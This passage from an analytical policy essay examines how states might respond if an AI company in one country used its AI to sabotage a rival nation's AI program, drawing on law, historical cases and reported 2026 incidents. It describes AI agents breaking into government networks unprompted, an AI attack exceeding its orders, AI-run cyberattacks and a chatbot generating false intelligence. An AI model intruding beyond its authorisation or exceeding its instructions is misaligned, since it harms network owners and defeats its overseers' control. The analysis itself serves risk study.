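Some governments claim that a state that has been attacked may use force inside a country whose government is "unwilling or unable" to stop a private attacker. The *Caroline* dispute was partly about this, since the steamer was privately owned and the American authorities had not stopped their citizens from helping the Canadian rebels. The modern version of the argument comes from counterterrorism. In September 2014 the United States told the UN that it could strike the Islamic State in Syria without Syria's consent because the Syrian government could not or would not confront the group.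 Britain, Australia and Turkey have made similar arguments, and Mexico and Brazil have objected to reading Article 51 of the UN Charter so broadly.

The International Court has given the doctrine little support. In a 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank, it described self-defense as a response to an armed attack by one state on another. A year later, in a case between Congo and Uganda, it declined to decide whether large attacks by irregular forces could also justify it. *Corfu Channel* doesn't help B much either. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission, and the Court found that this violated Albanian sovereignty.

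Supporters of the doctrine attach conditions. Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, proposed in 2012 that the victim should normally ask the host government to deal with the threat, give it reasonable time, and judge whether its plan would work. B would be asking A to find and switch off a very powerful AI, perhaps within hours. If A replied that it was trying but couldn't, that would help to show that A had not directed the company, but A would also be admitting that it was unable to stop the company.

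States have mostly used this argument against countries whose governments were weak or already fighting a civil war. A, by contrast, would be home to the world's most powerful AI and might have nuclear weapons. A missile fired at the company's data center could kill A's citizens, and A would almost certainly call it an armed attack, whatever doctrine B cited. If the company had rented computers abroad, B might prefer to strike those. A host country such as the United Arab Emirates would be less able to hit back than A, though it would have had even less to do with the operation.

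### The *Alabama* and the Jameson Raid

During the American Civil War, the Confederacy ordered warships from private British shipyards. The most destructive was the *Alabama*, which John Laird's company built at Birkenhead. British law forbade anyone to equip a warship for use against a country at peace with Britain, and Charles Francis Adams, the American minister in London, gave the government evidence that the ship was for the Confederacy. The papers were delayed with a law officer who had fallen ill, and by the time the order to detain the ship came, in July 1862, it had already left. It took on its guns in the Azores and captured or destroyed more than sixty American merchant ships before a US warship sank it in 1864.

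The United States, already fighting one war, threatened to attack Britain but did not. In September 1863, when two more powerful ships were nearly ready at Laird's yard, Adams wrote to the foreign secretary that it would be superfluous to point out that "this is war". The British government had just decided to hold the ships, and it later bought them for its navy.

In the Treaty of Washington of 1871, Britain expressed regret and agreed to arbitration under a rule that a neutral government must use "due diligence" to stop such ships from leaving. In 1872 the arbitrators awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold but refused to consider its claims for indirect losses, such as the cost of a longer war. By the same reasoning, A would owe B for the ruined chips but not for B's lost position in AI, which B would probably value far more.

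Two powerful states settled a serious injury with money, which might encourage a government in A's position. But they settled ten years after the *Alabama* sailed, when the United States had won its war and the ship had sunk. B would still be falling behind, and the AI that attacked it would still exist. Laird's company also only built the ship, which the Confederate navy then used to sink American ships, whereas an AI company that carried out the operation would have both built the AI and used it to attack B.

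The Jameson Raid is a closer parallel. The British South Africa Company governed what became Rhodesia under a royal charter and had its own police. On December 29, 1895, its administrator, Leander Starr Jameson, led about 500 men into the Transvaal, an independent Boer republic with rich gold mines, to support an uprising in Johannesburg that never took place. The Boers captured them within days. Cecil Rhodes, who was both the company's managing director and prime minister of Britain's Cape Colony, was behind the plot.

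Joseph Chamberlain, the British colonial secretary, disowned the raid while it was still under way. The Transvaal handed Jameson over to Britain, where a court convicted him under the Foreign Enlistment Act, which Parliament had strengthened in 1870 largely because of the *Alabama*. He was sentenced to fifteen months in prison but released within five, and in 1904 he became prime minister of the Cape. A parliamentary committee censured Rhodes, but the company kept its charter. The committee cleared Chamberlain, though historians still argue about how much he knew.

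The Transvaal didn't retaliate at once. The raid had failed, and Britain was much stronger. Instead, the Transvaal bought modern rifles and artillery from Europe and made an alliance with the neighboring Orange Free State. The German emperor sent the Transvaal's president a telegram of congratulations, which infuriated the British public and gave the Boers some hope of foreign help. In October 1899 the two republics went to war with Britain. The Boer leader Jan Smuts later called the raid "the real declaration of war", though the war had several causes, including gold and the political rights of foreigners in the Transvaal.

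Under today's rules, Britain might have been responsible for the raid regardless of what Chamberlain knew. Article 5 covers companies that a state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, and Article 7 covers them even when they exceed that authority. An AI company ordinarily has no such authority. But if A had authorized the company by law to defend the country's networks, B could argue that the operation abused that public role.

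### What State A could do about its company

A's government might not learn of the operation before B's did, and would have to act while B was still choosing a response. The table below assumes that the company destroyed hardware, as in variant 2, and really did act alone. The last column is conjecture.

| A's choice | What B may lawfully do | What B is likely to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecute the managers | Claim compensation if A failed in its duty to prevent the attack; B can less easily call A unwilling | Wait if the arrests are quick; distrust a slow trial or a light sentence |
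| Seize the AI and shut it down | Claim compensation; B has little basis for force once the threat is over | Demand proof that the system is off |
| Hand over suspects | Try them in its own courts | Take A's denial more seriously, but keep worrying about the AI |
| Pay | Press any remaining claims, such as a guarantee against repetition | Take the money, rebuild and improve its defenses |
| Adopt the operation | Use necessary and proportionate force, as it could if A had ordered the attack | Retaliate against A itself |

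If A is the United States, prosecutors would have several statutes to choose from. The Neutrality Act of 1794 makes it a crime to launch a "military or naval expedition" from American soil against a country with which the United States is at peace. In 1981 the government used it against men who had planned to sail from Louisiana and overthrow the government of Dominica. The maximum sentence is three years. It isn't clear that an AI working through a network would count as an expedition. Under another federal law, conspiring in the United States to destroy certain property abroad carries a sentence of up to 25 years. That law covers public utilities and property belonging to a foreign government, so it might protect a power station or a state laboratory but not a private company's data center.

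The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, fits better. It covers foreign computers whose use affects American commerce, and intentionally damaging one can bring ten years in prison, or life if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes a death. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an unresolved debate over whether this law reaches companies whose AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) break into systems unprompted. That uncertainty would matter less here, because the managers meant to do the damage.

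The Act exempts lawfully authorized intelligence activity, so they might argue that an American intelligence agency had approved the operation. This defense could save them in an American court, but it would be very damaging to the United States abroad, because B would quote it as evidence that the government was involved.

Prosecution takes months, and B would care more about whether the AI could strike again next week. American courts can issue search warrants in hours and order the forfeiture of equipment used in hacking. The government could also pressure the cloud company that owns the chips. Taking over the whole firm would be harder. The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' and allocate materials, but it contains no general power to seize a company. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's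 steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The government may gain new powers. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) mentions proposed legislation to require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems.

All of this assumes that A's police could switch off the company's AI. A system that could shut down data centers across a nuclear-armed country might also be able to defeat A's government. Even a successful seizure could alarm B, which would find it hard to tell whether A had locked the AI away or acquired it. A could reassure B by destroying the system in front of foreign inspectors, but few governments would give up something so powerful.

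Handing over the managers would be a strong gesture, but A is unlikely to do it. The United States has no extradition treaty with China and generally can't extradite anyone without a treaty or a statute. A would also be giving B the people who knew how to build the most powerful AI in the world. But refusing is risky too. The United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001 after the Taliban refused to surrender Osama bin Laden.

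Payment would be easier. Most companies could not pay the $30 billion suggested earlier for B's chips, but a rich state easily could. A could go further and supply replacement chips. That would largely undo the operation, so it would do more than any statement to convince B that A had not wanted it. A government that privately shared the company's fear of rival AI would be very reluctant to supply them.

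The last option is for A to adopt the operation as its own, which may tempt it more than any government would admit beforehand. The company has already taken the risk, the rivals are crippled, and A is ahead. But if A claimed the operation, it would give up the legal argument that protects it from a forcible response. A small state that took the company under its protection would face the same choice with far less ability to deter B. A government could also try to keep the benefit without claiming the act, by condemning and fining the company but leaving the AI running. The Transvaal saw something similar after the Jameson Raid and responded by arming.

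### How governments reacted in 2026

No company has carried out such an operation, but in 2026 companies' AI systems entered other people's networks without permission, including government networks. On July 24, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about OpenAI models that had accessed Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI software, during a test. An OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government system five weeks before the notice, but nobody in the government knew about it yet.

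OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model to research medical spending. When it met obstacles, it gained unauthorized access to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, dates the unauthorized access to June 19, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12. It told Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, on September 10 by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office heard nine days later.

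Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 24. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), he called it "obviously unacceptable" and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government. He said he had expressed Australia's "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. He announced a taskforce, a referral to a parliamentary committee, and urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offense that the federal police should investigate, but no measures against the United States.

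OpenAI apologized five days later and acknowledged that it should have notified the government sooner (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). On October 2 it disclosed that it had also hacked another Australian government agency (ABC News, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026).

By November Australia was planning permanent measures. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported plans for an AI safety regulator with "significant penalties" for companies that break safety rules or don't report incidents quickly. Officials had also recommended that the government consider making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model's harmful conduct. Albanese now described the breach as "completely unacceptable"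 but its direct effects as "minor". When asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law, he did not answer directly. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), said it was unclear whether OpenAI had broken any law.

The official inquiry by the prime minister's department, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, called OpenAI's initial disclosure "inadequate" and urged the government to consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. It also recommended exchanging staff with AI companies and encouraging them to open research centers in Australia, partly to gain "leverage" over them. With no leading AI company of its own, Australia evidently felt it needed to stay on good terms with foreign ones, even while it prepared to punish them.

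OpenAI had notified more than 100 other affected organizations about its agents' activity by September 26, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026) reported incidents involving the US education and commerce departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission, all without the company's knowledge. A public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Since January 2026, California's Civil Code has barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

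In one incident, the operator was a government body. Cai, in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*, reported that agents being tested at Britain's AI Security Institute had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" directed at real people. The institute is part of the British government, so under Article 4 its conduct counts as Britain's own, without any need to show that the state controlled a private company. Holding Britain responsible would still require showing that the agents' actions were the institute's conduct and had broken an international obligation.

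Australia's response is the best evidence of how a government treats a foreign company whose AI breaks into its systems, but it is weak evidence of how a government would respond to the operation. The breach was an accident, the company reported it and apologized, and investigators found no sign that it had affected any individual. Australia is also a close ally of the United States. A government that lost 60% of its AI chips to a deliberate attack would have far stronger reasons to go beyond regulation, especially if the home state were a rival. The comparison fits the early days of variant 1 better, when B might have found a few corrupted training runs and taken them for one company's accident. Australia knew whose agent had entered the portal because OpenAI had told it, and even then a journalist asked Albanese whether there was "a state actor behind this".

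## Would a state know that it had been attacked, and by whom?

An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, and Australia learned of it 83 days later, only because the company sent an email. State B couldn't count on being told. If nobody claimed the operation, B's government would have to notice that something was wrong, rule out an accident, identify the AI system that did the damage, find out who had given the order, and decide whether to accuse anyone in public. In variant 1, B might never get past noticing that something was wrong. In variant 2, B would soon know that somebody had attacked it, but might spend months working out who.

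### A bug or an attack?

Large training runs often go wrong. While training its biggest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and attributed most of them to hardware. Those faults stopped the run, whereas in variant 1 the run continues and produces a worse model. Developers usually predict from smaller models how well a big one should do, so they would notice a large shortfall. But the cause could also be bad data, a coding mistake or a method that didn't work at a larger scale, and most researchers would look for their own error first. The planners of Stuxnet reportedly relied on the same tendency, expecting Iran's engineers to blame bad parts or incompetence when the centrifuges failed.

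The best evidence of sabotage would be an unusual number of AI training runs failing at around the same time. Suppose one large run in five disappoints for ordinary reasons (an invented figure), and ten developers in B and C each finish one in the same few months. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of six or more is about 0.6%. But B's government would see the pattern only if it collected the results, and companies hide failures from competitors and investors. The failures might also have a shared, innocent cause, since many developers use the same chips and software, and one bad update could spoil all their runs. An operator that spoiled only a few runs might escape notice. If damaging AI incidents become "a persistent feature of the environment", as RAND (2026), an American research institute, thinks they may, each new failure will look a little less suspicious.

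Everyone would soon realize that variant 2 was deliberate. Accidents can disable computers around the world at once, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines and many people suspected a cyberattack. But CrowdStrike admitted responsibility within hours, technicians could repair the machines, and the crash hit airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries. It is very hard to imagine an accident that would permanently ruin 60% of the AI chips in two allied countries and leave everyone else's running.

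Variant 3 could be more confusing if the chips survived, because power grids also fail without being attacked. Spain's government took seven weeks to publish its explanation of the April 2025 blackout, which turned out not to be a cyberattack. By then a judge had opened an inquiry into possible sabotage.

### Clues that AI would remove

Investigators have often traced hackers through their habits. In 2014 the security company FireEye found that 89% of one group's malware was created between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. Moscow time, and that some of it contained Russian-language settings. Reused code can also help identify hackers. It helped investigators trace WannaCry, the malware that locked hospital computers in Britain in 2017, to North Korea.

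AI agents can work at any hour, write in any language and produce new tools for each job. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, counts a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 as the first AI-orchestrated cyberattack. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, a human chose the targets and the general direction, and Anthropic's Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work that would once have needed people. Humans stepped in only four to six times, which gives investigators little evidence of their working hours.

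Anthropic still concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but it had an advantage that most investigators lack, because the attackers were using its own service. Providers' records can reveal a lot. Lyngaas reported in *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* that the official had used the chatbot "like a diary" to document a covert campaign against dissidents abroad. But if the operator is an AI company, the suspect holds the records. B would have to ask A's government to seize them, and then decide whether to believe what A handed over.

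A skilled attack used to suggest that a state was responsible, but that clue is also weakening. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with humans at offensive cyber operations and reached the conclusion in their title, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, expects AI to ease the shortage of experts, which has been the main limit on such attacks so far. For an ordinary hack, this lengthens the list of suspects.

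The list of suspect systems would probably be short, because only a few developers could have an AI able to disable most of the AI chips in two countries. B might guess within days which system was used, though this depends on how well it can judge rivals' AI progress from outside. It would be less sure who had used the system. The developer might have acted on its own initiative or on A's orders, or a foreign intelligence service might have stolen a copy and used it.

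### Who was spared

B's analysts would quickly list which data centers still worked. If A's did, A would be the obvious suspect, because it had gained the most. B could learn even more from which of A's companies had been spared. A private operator that wanted to stop all its rivals would have to disable the ones at home as well. If only one company in A still had working chips, B should suspect that company. If they all did, B should consider A's government more likely, though a company might spare its domestic rivals out of patriotism or fear of the police.

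Suppose B initially thinks that A's government and a lone company are equally likely to be responsible. It also thinks there is a 90% chance that the government would spare every company in A, and a 30% chance that a lone company would. If B sees that every company in A was spared, it should put the chance that the government was responsible at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If B then retaliated against the government, there would be a 25% chance that the government had not ordered the attack.

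The calculation also leaves out deception. Another state could deliberately spare A so that B would blame A and the two would fight. If A were the attacker, it could destroy some of its own older chips to pass as a victim. Even without deception, A's chips might have survived because A had better defenses or a different supplier.

### Three ways to blame the wrong party

Officials have mistaken private hackers for a state before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers, and some officials suspected Iraq. The FBI traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them. If B made the same mistake about a company in A, it might treat a crime as an armed attack by A.

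Attackers also plant false evidence. Malware disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, and parts of it matched the tools of a North Korean group. About a month later, researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that somebody had forged the match. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. An AI that had studied every published investigation could presumably forge such evidence better, and could plant evidence pointing to several different culprits at once.

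B would find it even harder to tell whether an AI had gone beyond its orders. A's government might have told its system to spy on B's data centers, or to corrupt a few training runs, and the system might have destroyed the hardware instead. B's investigators could correctly identify the system and the government behind it and still be wrong about what A had decided to do. A would say that it never intended the damage, but so would a government that had ordered it. After the accidental break-ins by AI agents in 2026, B could not dismiss the excuse as absurd.

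### How long attribution has taken

Governments have usually needed weeks or months to make a formal accusation:

| Attack | Came to light | Formal accusation | Delay | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | November 2014 | US accuses North Korea | 25 days | FBI had "enough information to conclude" |
| WannaCry | May 2017 | US and Britain accuse North Korea | 7 months | Britain: "highly likely" |
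| NotPetya, which wiped computers in Ukraine and beyond | June 2017 | US and Britain accuse Russia | Almost 8 months | Britain: "almost certainly" |
| Winter Olympics | February 2018 | US charges Russian officers | 2 years 8 months | Criminal indictment |
| SolarWinds, a spying campaign through tampered software | December 2020 | US accuses Russia's foreign intelligence service | 4 months | US: "high confidence" |
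| Viasat, a satellite network that Ukraine's forces used | February 2022 | US, Britain and the EU accuse Russia | 11 weeks | Britain: "almost certain" |

These delays are measured from when somebody noticed the attack. The SolarWinds intruders had been distributing tampered software for about nine months before they were noticed. The United States and Israel have still not officially admitted to Stuxnet, sixteen years after it came to light.

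Governments often identify an attacker before they say so publicly, though. Within about two weeks of the Olympic attack, the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence already blamed Russia. Governments accuse existing enemies even faster. Ukraine's security service accused Russia of NotPetya within days, while its partners took almost eight months. B would probably accuse A quickly too if A was already its main rival. B might be right, as Ukraine was, but it would have moved quickly in good part because of the existing hostility.

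B might also identify A and keep quiet, because an accusation can reveal how B's spies found out and commits the government to responding. But B would need to name the attacker to get much help from allies, and they would want evidence. Nearly all of B's evidence would be digital, and A could say that B had faked it. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in August that simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, which he thinks will make it harder to "generate that unity of effort" against an attacker (Defense One, 2026).

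### The Chinese ship

B's analysts would also be using AI, and it could give them a false answer. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) revealed that the report was false.

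According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst also had AI put the result in the military's usual report format, which apparently made the mistake look like ordinary, finished intelligence. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying.

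The account rests on four anonymous sources, one of whom said that the episode "almost started a war". Biddle's claim that it could have led to human extinction seems exaggerated, since people caught the error in time and a boarding is many steps short of a nuclear exchange. But B's officials would find it harder to catch such an error. The Americans could recheck the intelligence on a single ship, while B would be sorting through the records of thousands of damaged machines as the public demanded to know who did it. CNN also found no single standard in the US military and intelligence agencies for verifying what AI produces.

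### What officials did in exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise closest to B's problem. RAND ran it four times in 2025, with players acting as the US president's senior security advisers for two hours. In the scenario, a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening worldwide, and nobody knew the source.

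The players' preferred response depended on who was behind the attack, and the options were incompatible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. In the second half of the game, set a week later, they learned that AI agents under nobody's control had carried out the attack. A government that had spent that week mobilizing against China would have found it hard to ask for China's help.

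Current or former officials filled only 17 of the 50 places in the four runs. The rest went to analysts, many of them junior. The exercise also had no human operator who stood to gain from the attack, so the players never had to distinguish a company from its government.

*A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, by Harding and Dickson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes three games that tested American policy experts, each with a different attacker. In the Russian game, a blackout indirectly caused a few deaths, and security firms disagreed about who was responsible. Some players were willing to "jump the gun" and accuse Russia, while others thought they could do little until they were sure.

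In the Chinese game, a cyberattack on a Chicago water plant poisoned thousands of people. The evidence against China was weak, but China was also moving against Taiwan, and that seemed to remove most of the doubts. In the Iranian game, the evidence was strong, thousands died when a dam broke, and the players immediately wanted military strikes. The death toll, the certainty and the opponent's strength all changed from game to game, so the results can't show which mattered most. They do suggest that B would accept weaker evidence if the operation came during a crisis with A.

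Most of the CSIS players also said that the attacker's intent didn't matter, particularly when many people had died. But RAND's players wanted a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. If B's leaders thought like the CSIS players, A would gain little by proving that its AI had exceeded its orders.

Officials can lose time even when they know what type of attacker they face. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which senior German, Dutch and French officials handled a crisis caused by criminals exploiting a fictional AI model. With no agreed threshold for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing, and they had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks.

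### Strike early or wait?

Waiting gives B better evidence but also gives the operator time to grow stronger. Suppose B is considering an attack on its main suspect. Let *p* be the chance that the suspect is guilty, *L* the loss B would prevent by striking a guilty operator now, and *W* the harm from striking an innocent one. Striking is better than holding back if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, or equivalently if *p* exceeds *W* / (*W* + *L*).

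If a mistaken strike would be three times as bad as letting a guilty operator continue, B needs to be more than 75% sure of the operator's guilt before striking. In the earlier example, B reached 75% from a list of surviving data centers alone. If B then came to believe that the operator was about to become twice as dangerous, the requirement would fall to 60%, though the evidence hadn't changed. Similarly, uncertainty about further attacks made players in RAND's exercises favor more aggressive responses. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that, in a related exercise on a race to AGI, players who saw an advantage in moving first wanted more aggressive action.

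Nuclear weapons raise the level of certainty B would need before striking. If a mistaken strike on A could bring a nuclear reply, *W* might be a hundred times *L*, and B would need to be 99% sure. Even a correct strike could bring the same reply, or fail because the operator was already too strong. *L* would then be small or negative, and better evidence wouldn't help. So the case for striking early is strongest when B thinks it can still stop the operator but will soon lose the chance. B would have to judge both points in the first days, when it had the least information.

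RAND's players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as better protecting military communications and isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised. B could take the same steps while it investigated. But if B disconnected its remaining AI data centers, it would halt its own AI program, as the operator had wanted.

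## What have states done when strategic programs or data centers were attacked?

Nobody has attacked a frontier AI program, but Israel and the United States have attacked nuclear programs in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Those countries hoped their nuclear programs would make them much more powerful, much as B hopes AI will. In 2026, Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked ordinary data centers, a few of which did AI work. The victims' responses ranged from saying almost nothing to fighting a regional war.

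### Iraq and Syria

On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets bombed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that France had built for Iraq and that was not yet running. The raid wrecked the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel announced the raid the next day. Iraq complained at once to the UN Security Council, which condemned the raid within two weeks, but Iraq did not retaliate militarily. Its president, Saddam Hussein, had invaded Iran nine months earlier and could hardly fight another war, especially against a stronger country that Iraq does not border.

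Iraq did respond by trying much harder to get a bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had no firm plan to build one before the raid, and that the raid led Saddam to set up a secret weapons program. Dan Reiter, another political scientist, has written that the nuclear program grew from about 400 scientists to 7,000. The program ended only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. During that war, Iraq fired missiles toward Israel's reactor at Dimona and missed.

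Israel destroyed another reactor on September 6, 2007, at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, later concluded that the building was very likely a reactor, and American officials said that North Korea had helped with it. Within hours, Syria reported that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped munitions. It complained to the UN but never retaliated. It denied having a reactor and cleared away the ruins within weeks.

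Israel had made it easier for Syria to hold back by keeping quiet about the raid. The Israeli government did not confirm it until March 2018, and Israeli planners reportedly reasoned that President Bashar al-Assad could choose not to retaliate if nobody forced him to admit the loss. Assad also had his own reason to keep quiet because he had been hiding the reactor from inspectors. But Syria was much weaker than Israel and might have held back anyway.

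B could copy Assad in variant 1, because only a few engineers and officials might know that anyone had corrupted the training runs. It couldn't in variant 2, because satellites can see large data centers and customers would notice when they stopped working.

### Stuxnet and the 2021 sabotage at Natanz

The Stuxnet malware broke roughly 1,000 of the 9,000 or so centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, around the end of 2009. In November 2010 Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. Engineers replaced the broken machines, and the plant was soon producing more enriched uranium than before.

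Hackers working for Iran began flooding the websites of American banks with traffic in December 2011, about 18 months after researchers discovered Stuxnet. According to American prosecutors, they hit 46 financial institutions by mid-2013 and at times locked out hundreds of thousands of customers. In August 2012, malware that American officials blamed on Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco.

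These attacks look like revenge for Stuxnet, and an American intelligence memo that later leaked described the bank attacks as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear program. But Iran had other grievances by then. Several of its nuclear scientists had been killed, computers at its oil ministry had been wiped, and Western governments had imposed severe sanctions on its oil and banks. Iran never claimed the attacks, so it could end them without explaining why. They stopped in 2013, the year Iranians elected a new president and his government signed an interim nuclear deal.

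Iran responded much faster after a second attack on Natanz. On April 11, 2021, an explosion cut the plant's power and damaged many centrifuges, several thousand by one Iranian lawmaker's account. Nobody reported any deaths. Iran blamed Israel, which did not formally admit responsibility. Two days after the explosion, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, three times its previous maximum, and it started within the week.

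Power reactors usually need uranium enriched to less than 5%, and weapons need about 90%. Enriching uranium to 60% takes nearly all the work needed to reach 90%. Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, called the decision to enrich to 60% an answer to the saboteurs' malice. He went no further partly because his diplomats were in Vienna negotiating an end to American sanctions, and the new stock of uranium gave them something to bargain with.

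Iran's faster enrichment killed nobody, but in the long run it was probably more dangerous than the attacks on the banks. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of 60% uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further, and Israel cited this stockpile when it went to war. B could likewise respond to the operation without attacking anyone, by rebuilding its AI program in secret and dropping whatever safety rules had slowed it down. An operator that feared unsafe AI might consider this worse than a missile strike.

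### Iran in 2025 and 2026

On June 13, 2025, Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists in their homes. Iran launched drones within hours and ballistic missiles the same evening. It fired about 550 missiles over twelve days, killing around 30 people in Israel. Israeli attacks killed roughly 1,000 in Iran.

The United States joined in on June 22, when its bombers hit the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and another nuclear site at Isfahan. Satellite images showed severe damage, but it was unclear how much enriched uranium had survived. Iran responded quite differently to the Americans than it had to Israel. Less than two days later, it fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. Iranian officials said they had matched the number of bombs the Americans had dropped. They also gave advance notice. The Americans had already moved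 most of their aircraft off the base, and nobody was hurt. President Trump thanked Iran for the warning and announced a ceasefire within hours.

Both sides could therefore claim victory. Iran had visibly hit an American base, and Trump had no dead soldiers to avenge. Iran's military losses mattered as well as the choreography. Israel had destroyed much of its air defense and many of its missile launchers, so Iran had strong reason to keep the United States from staying in the war.

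The ceasefire lasted eight months. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel launched a much larger attack on Iran's leaders and armed forces, and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Iran immediately fired missiles and drones, this time at Arab countries as well as Israel and American bases. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers carry much of the world's oil.

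This war has been much harder to stop. The two sides agreed on a ceasefire in April, but the United States then imposed a naval blockade, and by July they were fighting again. Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026) reports that a memorandum they signed in June collapsed within days. By October they were talking only through mediators, and Iran said the United States had accepted some of its seven conditions but left others unclear. Each government now had deaths to respond to. In July Trump vowed to make Iran pay "many times over" for three American soldiers killed in Jordan and Iraq.

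The 2026 war is a poor guide to what a state does after losing only a strategic program, because Iran had also lost its head of state. But it shows that an attacked government may retaliate against companies and against countries that had not attacked it.

### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Iran's targets included buildings belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) dates the first strikes to March 1, the day after the war began. Drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage and power failures, and the water used to put out fires caused further damage. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, writes that these were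 probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers.

The disruption seemed local and limited at first, Chan (2026) reported in *Iran’s revenge*. But the outages reached banks, payment services and delivery apps across the region. AWS divides each of its cloud regions into separate zones so that if one fails, the others can take over. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so many customers' backup plans failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

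Iran continued to attack data centers. In early April its Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed an Amazon center in Bahrain in retaliation for assassinations of Iranians, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). They had warned technology companies beforehand. Their statement, quoted in Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*, described the center as one of seven targets with links to the United States or Israel. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* adds that an attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai about a month after the first strikes, and that Iran then named eighteen large technology companies as legitimate targets.

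In July the Guards claimed to have hit Amazon in Bahrain again, this time with cruise missiles. Kamiar (2026), in *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, reported that the Guards called this a response to an American attack the day before on Darkhovin, a nuclear power plant under construction. Neither Amazon nor the two governments concerned had confirmed the strike. If it happened, Iran retaliated for an attack on a nuclear site by attacking a data center.

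#### What Amazon lost

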